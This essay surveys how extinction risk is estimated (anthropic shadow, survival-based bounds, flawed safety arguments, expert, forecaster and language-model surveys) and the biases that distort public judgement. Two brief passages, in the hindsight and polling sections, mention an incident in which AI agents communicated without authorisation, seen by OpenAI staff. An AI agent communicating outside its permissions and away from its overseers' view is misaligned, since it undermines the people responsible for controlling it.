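In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, eruptions would hit 500, and people would survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivor would ever find one in the record.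 Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill us all.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out part of the evidence. The example assumes a known 50 per cent chance, whereas a real observer has to infer the chance from the record. To do that, the observer should consider how likely the whole record is, including people's survival.

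Suppose people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption. Of a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, about 540 would have that history. Of a million where the chance is 1 in 11, about 38,600 would. That history is therefore about 72 times as likely under the lower chance, and the observed frequency of 1 in 11 is a fair estimate. The 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption reduces both counts equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

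Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology. She would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so no selection effect applies to her, and she would use the observed frequency without adjusting it. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, so they should reach the same estimate.

Some commenters in an online discussion of Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) looked for assumptions under which an effect would remain. In one example with two inhabited planets, an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After the observer's planet survives one period, the probability of the higher risk falls to 36 per cent under one theory of how to reason about one's own existence and 39 per cent under a rival. It would stay at 50 per cent if survival were no evidence.

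Thomas has the better argument. Luck can produce a clean record, just as it can produce a run of tails from a fair coin, but the longer either lasts, the less well luck explains it.

### How low is the natural risk?

Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, used survival to limit the natural risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting this long would be

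(1 − 1/500)^2,000 = 1.8 per cent

Our ancestor *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries. With a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of that would be

(1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 = 2.7 per cent

The chapter gives both results as below 2 per cent, which is wrong for the second. The error matters little, because a risk of 1 in 4,600 would give a result of 2 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made the calculation more carefully. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). For several lengths of record, they calculated how high the yearly risk would have to be to make survival unlikely:

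| Record of survival | Yearly risk if survival had a 10% chance | Yearly risk if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 over a century. A higher risk would make our survival surprising, but this doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the true risk is lower. Someone with strong independent reasons to think the risk is high could still think so.

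Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also accounted for the selection effect. They assumed that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its own past, so any species that makes the calculation must already have survived for a fairly long time. If science arises by a single chance event, correcting for this less than doubles the bounds. The bounds fail only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, with practically no chance of arriving early, and they think this is implausible. Thomas argues that no correction is needed even in that case. Although the two sides disagree about the reasoning, they reach almost the same bound.

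Other evidence is also consistent with a low natural risk of extinction. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may occur once every 17,000 years, by one estimate, but few of them can have threatened the whole human species. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years was about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

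### Why the bound doesn't cover new technology

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Applying the same method to the 81 years that nuclear weapons have existed gives a bound of about 1 in 35 a year, which would not rule out near-certain extinction within a century. The method is practically useless for a technology that is only a few years old.

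Technology can also worsen old dangers. Beckstead and Ord note that natural selection limits how deadly a disease can be, because one that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone destroys the population it lives in. Genetic engineering could remove that limit. In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed 60 per cent of mice, including mice immune to the original virus, while modifying the disease. By 2003, another team had raised the death rate to 100 per cent, though it also found treatments.

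The old record is still somewhat useful for such hybrid dangers. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. The same comparison can't be made for AI, because there was no ancient risk from AI.

The little evidence available suggests that human-made risks are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. Given both figures, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, and 1962 was an exceptional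 year. Even so, if only one nuclear war in 29,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year would have matched the 1-in-87,000 bound.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Scientists sometimes have a detailed argument that a new technology is safe, and the argument may give a tiny probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this probability holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

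P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10^-9. Readers think there is a 10^-3 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 10^-3 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first half of the formula gives just under 10^-9 and the second gives 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so refining the report's own calculation would barely change the total.

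A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physics may do better than medicine.

Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model built on it or the calculations. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of an error in the model. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were experts who knew a mistake could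 kill people, yet the yield was roughly two to four times what they predicted.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before physicists switched on a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, one analysis put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 × 10^-9 a year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the stated risk.

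Ord and colleagues say that this analysis contained a flaw, which went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. The analysis treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety without correcting for the selection effect. If Thomas is right, that correction was unnecessary. Either way, someone was mistaken about a published safety argument, so the example supports the general point.

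The correction raises the estimate in these cases because the stated risk is close to zero, but it lowers estimates close to 100 per cent. Suppose someone argues that an AI catastrophe is 99 per cent certain. If the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were, the corrected estimate is about 80 per cent.

### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

The hardest number to find is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. In the example above, the result depends almost entirely on it:

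| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 in a talk. When the figure is that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the physicists are wrong.

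Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. There were 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the chance that the safety case was flawed was one in 10,000, then P(X|not A), the chance of the collider killing everyone given a flawed safety case, would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume it was that low without further argument.

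That seems too strict. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger, so we fall back on everything else we know. For a disaster that requires several unproven physical effects at once, the remaining chance could be far below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

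Independent arguments are the best way to reduce the unknown part. Mangano and a colleague gave three arguments that the collider is safe. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes would decay at once. Second, if they didn't decay, they should keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, we would already have seen harm from those made by cosmic rays. Third, if black holes that are both stable and neutral could swallow the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument matters only if the first fails, and the third only if both do.

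If each of three arguments had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some physics, and their authors may share a hope that the experiment is safe, so the chance that all three are flawed is higher.

The formula can show that a tiny stated risk is too low to be credible, but it can't determine the true risk. It is also of limited help with AI, because no accepted safety argument for advanced AI gives a number to correct, so anyone who wants a number has to ask people for their opinions.

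### What forecasters and experts say

The largest attempt to collect careful opinions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They made forecasts, explained them and argued with one another. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

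In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Extinction included a fall in world population to below 5,000.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The groups probably disagreed about how to weigh the evidence, such as whether a theoretical argument about AI should outweigh humanity's record of surviving new technologies. If they had disagreed only because they knew different facts, sharing those facts should have brought them closer.

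Later results have not settled who is right. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 shorter-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

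The form of the question can affect the estimate far more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very rare events, and their median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million. People who answer in percentages may treat 1 per cent as the smallest natural answer, while examples of rare events may push answers down too far. The 600,000-fold difference for AI suggests that many people have no settled probability to report, though the experiment doesn't show which form is better or whether trained forecasters would be swayed as easily.

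Surveys also cover different events. The tournament's median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that, by 2100, some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. A 2026 MIT study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. It also covered global catastrophe, so its results are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

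Another common question, which sets no deadline, is how likely AI is to cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 16 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question in November 2026, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much.

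This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Language models learn from much the same text, including published surveys of experts, so their agreement adds little to the information already in that text. Eighteen per cent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk also doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

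More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some information about their own abilities, but the study can't distinguish this explanation from differences in training. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and more time spent reasoning barely changed the estimates.

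### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability and argued that none works for extinction by AI. Past frequencies can't be used because nothing similar has happened. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might end humanity. The third way is personal judgement, but no one can check its accuracy for an event this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such estimates as guesses that look more rigorous than they are.

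They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's unverifiable guess is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether or not the risk is high.

People who take the risk seriously have made some of the same criticisms. In 2014, Beckstead and Ord discussed a survey in which leading AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 8 per cent. They advised against taking the figure at face value, because the researchers were experts in building AI rather than in predicting its effects on society, and only 29 of the 100 people approached replied. Beckstead and Ord still thought the answers justified deeper investigation, since nobody could rule the danger out.

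*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the shuttle's fatal launch in 1986. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed expert opinion. A government that ignores extinction risk because the estimates are poor is still making a choice, since it is in effect assuming that the risk is negligible, and that assumption is no better supported.

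Any frightening story could then justify any policy, as long as the claimed harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This is true of the published medians, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that those medians measure anything.

A made-up policy shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and would reduce the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the cost of each life it would save on average is:

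| Chance of extinction from AI | Source of the figure | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Median expert | about $4,000 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | about $33,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | Public, answering in odds | about $3.8 billion |

In the nuclear accident figures given earlier, each death counts as a loss of $6 million. By that standard, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 50,000. Experts and superforecasters can therefore disagree by a factor of eight and still support the same programme. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters more if it means the true chance could be below that. Nobody has shown that the chance is so low, but a survey can't rule it out.

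The weakest assumption in the example is that the programme would reduce the risk by a tenth. The surveys described here collected estimates of how likely extinction is, not of how much a given policy would change that likelihood. A badly designed policy could even increase the risk, for instance by moving research to less careful developers. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that even an accurate probability of extinction can't justify a costly restriction by itself.

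## Which biases distort public judgement of extreme risks?

People tend to overreact to a rare danger that someone describes vividly and to underrate one that has never harmed them. They also respond only weakly to the number of lives at stake. Much of the evidence comes from small gambles and hypothetical questions, so it is unclear how strong these errors are when voters judge a new technology.

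The first survey of the subject was a 2008 book chapter by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He gathered psychology experiments and argued that people would make the same mistakes when thinking about the end of the world as they did in the experiments, because higher stakes don't improve people's reasoning. Most of the main experimental findings have held up, but one of the most famous has not.

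### Causes of death in the news

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied how it might mislead people about causes of death (*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, 1978). They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

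Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but the students, on average, judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. Only about a fifth of each group picked strokes over all accidents combined, although strokes killed 85 per cent more people.

Lichtenstein and colleagues partly blame news coverage for these biases. The local newspaper they checked reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. Telling people about the biases in advance did not help them avoid the errors.

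Later studies support only half of this account. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the American data together with two later studies, one of 45 people in Germany and one of 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic deaths too much coverage. But people overestimated dramatic deaths relative to quiet ones only in the American data, and the combined results were evidence against such a bias. Pachur suggests that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the news.

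That would be a sensible way to judge heart disease, but it can't work for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The original list of causes also left out any whose death toll varied greatly from year to year. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about heavy-tailed hazards, though writers on extreme risk often cite it.

### Floods and short memories

Yudkowsky cites research from outside the laboratory showing that people on flood plains refused insurance even when subsidies made it far cheaper than the expected damage. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates suggested that people treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen.

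Flood defences can reinforce this mistake. A levee stops the small floods that would remind people of the danger, so they take fewer precautions. When a flood overtops the levee, it does so much more damage that the average yearly damage can be higher than before the levee was built.

In a 2014 study of insurance records from American communities, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood and then fell back over most of a decade. Policies also increased by about a third as much in communities that had stayed dry but were in the same television market. One flood normally changes the long-run risk very little, so memory and news coverage probably explain much of the increase. People may also refuse insurance for other reasons, such as expecting the government to pay for the damage.

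Similarly, in a 2023 poll covering more than 140 countries, people who had experienced climate hazards tended to see climate change as a greater risk, according to AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide*. This is only a correlation, and people in more dangerous places may have good reason to worry more.

### Described risks and experienced risks

How people learn about a risk helps explain whether they overreact to it or ignore it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered gambles for small sums to 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the exact odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice for real money.

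| Choice, in points worth 2 cents each | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The gamble in the last row most resembles a disaster. Most students who read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid a rare large one, whereas most who learned by sampling took the risk. Across all six gambles in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, and those who sampled chose as if it were less likely.

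Much of the difference arises because people look at too few examples. The students typically clicked each button about seven times. In seven clicks, the chance of never seeing an event that happens 10 per cent of the time is 48 per cent. Eighteen of the 25 students who sampled the 10 per cent chance of winning 32 never saw a win. Similarly, someone who faces a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year has about a 60 per cent chance of going 50 years without one.

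Later studies confirmed the effect but found it was smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, but much smaller when both options were gambles. Small samples were the main cause, though some of the gap remained even when people saw representative outcomes. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, by Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), agrees that some form of the gap exists but concludes that its causes and exact nature are still unclear.

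The gap could help explain why experts and the public disagree. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent reads about the seizures in a leaflet, while a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a case. The doctor may worry too little about the side effect and the parent too much, even if both know the official figure. AI developers who use their systems every day without a disaster may underestimate the risk of one for the same reason as the doctor.

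Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, apply the idea to South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and after so many false alarms, most South Koreans came to see the threat as smaller and learned to ignore the tests. Yet they reacted quickly to COVID-19, probably because a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had caused panic and made the threat of a new outbreak seem larger.

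Describing a risk can make people less careful. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) points to field studies in which telling people how often a rare hazard occurs led them to take more risks. Repeated reports that nothing has gone wrong may reassure people in much the same way as their own safe experience does. A regulator that published a monthly accident count could therefore make the public less cautious about a heavy-tailed technology.

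### Dread

Strong fear can make people pay less attention to probability. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the causes-of-death study, found that people's ratings of hazards depend heavily on what he called dread. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that people who feel such strong fear focus on the worst outcome and largely disregard how likely it is, which he called probability neglect.

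One of Sunstein's main pieces of evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss of $20 or a hypothetical electric shock. For the loss, the typical answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Fear may not fully explain the difference, because later experiments found that people are also less sensitive to probability with ordinary goods than with money.

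Vivid details can also make people willing to pay more for less protection. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average was $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. The whole-trip policy included everything in the other two, but terrorism on the flight home is easier to picture.

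After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch to driving caused about 1,600 extra road deaths over the following year, around six times the number who died aboard the hijacked planes. Jenny Su and colleagues, however, found no unusual nationwide increase in driving or road deaths. They found more road deaths only in the north-east, close to the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but road traffic did not increase.

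The American death toll is therefore uncertain. The fear is also harder to call irrational given that nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. Before the attacks, however, the public had shown little concern about hijackers using planes as weapons, because it had neither experienced such an attack nor encountered a vivid description of one. People can overlook an unprecedented risk for years and then overreact as soon as it first harms someone.

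### Judging a technology by how it feels

People can also misjudge risks by using their overall good or bad feeling about something as a shortcut, which is called the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, telling participants only about a technology's benefits or only about its risks. People who learned that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks smaller, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

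Emir Efendić and colleagues mostly replicated this in two larger studies published in 2022. The exception was that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. These experiments are closer to technology policy than most in this field, but they measure what people say right after reading a short text. Opinions built up over years may be harder to shift.

The shortcut is least reliable for powerful technologies, because the abilities that make them useful often make them dangerous too. The shortcut seems to matter less when people know a subject well. Yudkowsky cites a study of financial analysts, who expected unfamiliar shares they liked to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar shares, they correctly expected higher returns to come with higher risk. Yudkowsky admits he made the same mistake with AI. He expected it to bring more benefit than any other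 technology, and at first he felt no anxiety about it at all.

### Large numbers and fast growth

Scope neglect is the tendency for concern to hardly grow as the number of people or animals at risk increases. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

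This famous result is weaker than it seems. The survey also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population, and even 200,000 birds were about 2 per cent, so all three numbers may have seemed small. Exxon funded the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed more than 30 similar surveys and found that in most of them people were willing to pay more for larger benefits.

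People may pay more for a larger benefit, but far less than in proportion to its size. Yudkowsky reports a survey, which Carson himself co-wrote, about deaths from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk was about 600 times higher, people were willing to pay only four times as much to remove it. At that rate, a tenfold increase in deaths would raise the amount people were willing to pay by about 65 per cent. More recently, Maximilian Maier and colleagues asked over 2,000 people about donations to groups of different sizes, and found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups.

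People sometimes support a smaller benefit more strongly than a larger one. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate a plan to buy airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. The plan scored 10.4 when it was described as saving 150 lives and 13.6 when it was described as saving 98 per cent of 150 lives. People seem to find it hard to tell whether 150 lives is a lot, whereas 98 per cent is obviously close to the maximum.

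People also underestimate growth that compounds. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that had risen from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In tasks like this, two thirds of people commonly gave answers below a tenth of the correct number, and explaining exponential growth did not help.

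This error has appeared outside the laboratory. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake made them more supportive of social distancing. People also make better estimates when they hear that cases double every three days than when they hear that cases grow by 26 per cent a day, although the two rates are almost the same. But nobody can simply give the public the right growth rate for AI, because forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its progress.

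### Seeing it coming afterwards

Hindsight bias makes past disasters look more predictable than they were. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different outcome, and asked what odds they would have given beforehand. Each group rated the outcome it had heard as more likely than the other groups did. A review of 95 later studies confirmed the bias, but the average effect was fairly small.

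Hindsight bias can be large enough to change a legal verdict. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a court case about a drawbridge that might block a river and cause a flood. Among people told only what the city had known at the time, 24 per cent thought precautions were necessary. Among those told that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking precautions. Asking people to ignore the outcome made almost no difference.

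After an accident, people can see which warning mattered. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the *Challenger* disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious, including the false ones. This is also a reason to be cautious about blaming OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident, although its staff had directly seen the agents' unauthorised communication rather than just one vague signal among thousands.

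Hindsight bias also narrows the lessons people learn. After the attacks of September 2001, the American authorities banned box-cutters from planes to prevent a similar attack. Someone who believes that the attacks were predictable has little reason to prepare for other surprises.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that no experiments had yet dealt specifically with existential risk. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published the best-known such experiments in 2019, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between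 the first two outcomes or between the last two. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Only a minority did at first, but changing the scenario had a large effect. These are approximate results from the British sample:

| Scenario | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Humans die, with no further details | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
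| Humans become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% |
| Humans die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humans die, but any survivors would go on to build an extremely good future | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. This explanation fits the results well, but it is not obviously a mistake to see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 per cent of people than between that catastrophe and extinction. Of the 8 billion people alive, the catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion, so anyone who cares only about people now alive should judge the first difference greater. Whether future generations count as much is a moral question that an experiment can't settle.

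The experiment also measured how bad people think extinction would be, not how much they would do to prevent it. In six further studies in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted governments to spend far more on preventing extinction, but ranked it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and said the chance would have to be around 30 per cent for prevention to become the top priority. Arguments for ranking it higher had little effect.

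### What polls say about AI and extinction

Poll results on AI and extinction depend heavily on what pollsters ask people to judge. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June 2025.

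In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59 per cent of American adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. But only 9 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. In another of its surveys that year, 4 per cent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

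These answers are consistent, because someone can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, worry about it when a pollster mentions it, and still want governments to guard against it. But people give up nothing by agreeing that something should be a priority, so the 59 per cent is weak evidence of support for any particular policy. The public's direct estimates are also unstable, and change enormously when people give odds instead of percentages.

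Hardly anyone has experienced serious harm from AI, so most people's views must come from descriptions, including fictional ones. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were evidence. Films could make the danger seem more likely by making it easy to picture, or less likely by making it sound like science fiction, and these polls can't separate the two effects. The polls also predate the Hugging Face incident, which gave the public a real example.

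### What death counts leave out

Some apparent errors in public judgement are not errors if the public and the experts are measuring different things. In the late 1970s, Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year.

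The lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 items in an average year, but they expected a disastrous year to be far worse. For a heavy-tailed hazard, it is reasonable to care about the disastrous year, and the accident record suggests that engineers underestimated the largest losses. The public's fear also does harm, because nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

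Slovic also found that people care whether a risk is voluntary and whether those who bear it receive the benefits. In a death count, a skier who chose the danger counts the same as a child who lives beside a chemical plant. Someone who wants stricter rules for the plant than for skiing is making a moral judgement, and better statistics would not necessarily change it.

Group loyalties can also shape what people believe about the facts. In a 2012 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults about climate change. Disagreement between people with egalitarian values and those who favoured hierarchy and individualism was widest among those who knew the most science and were best with numbers. If ignorance caused the disagreement, it should have been narrowest in that group. The same pattern appeared for nuclear power. Kahan's explanation is that an individual's opinion on climate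 change has almost no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so people use their skills to defend their group's view.

In public arguments about AI and extinction, people seem to disagree mainly about predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly agreed about the present state of AI and about what would be bad, but disagreed about what will happen and what would cause it. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions.

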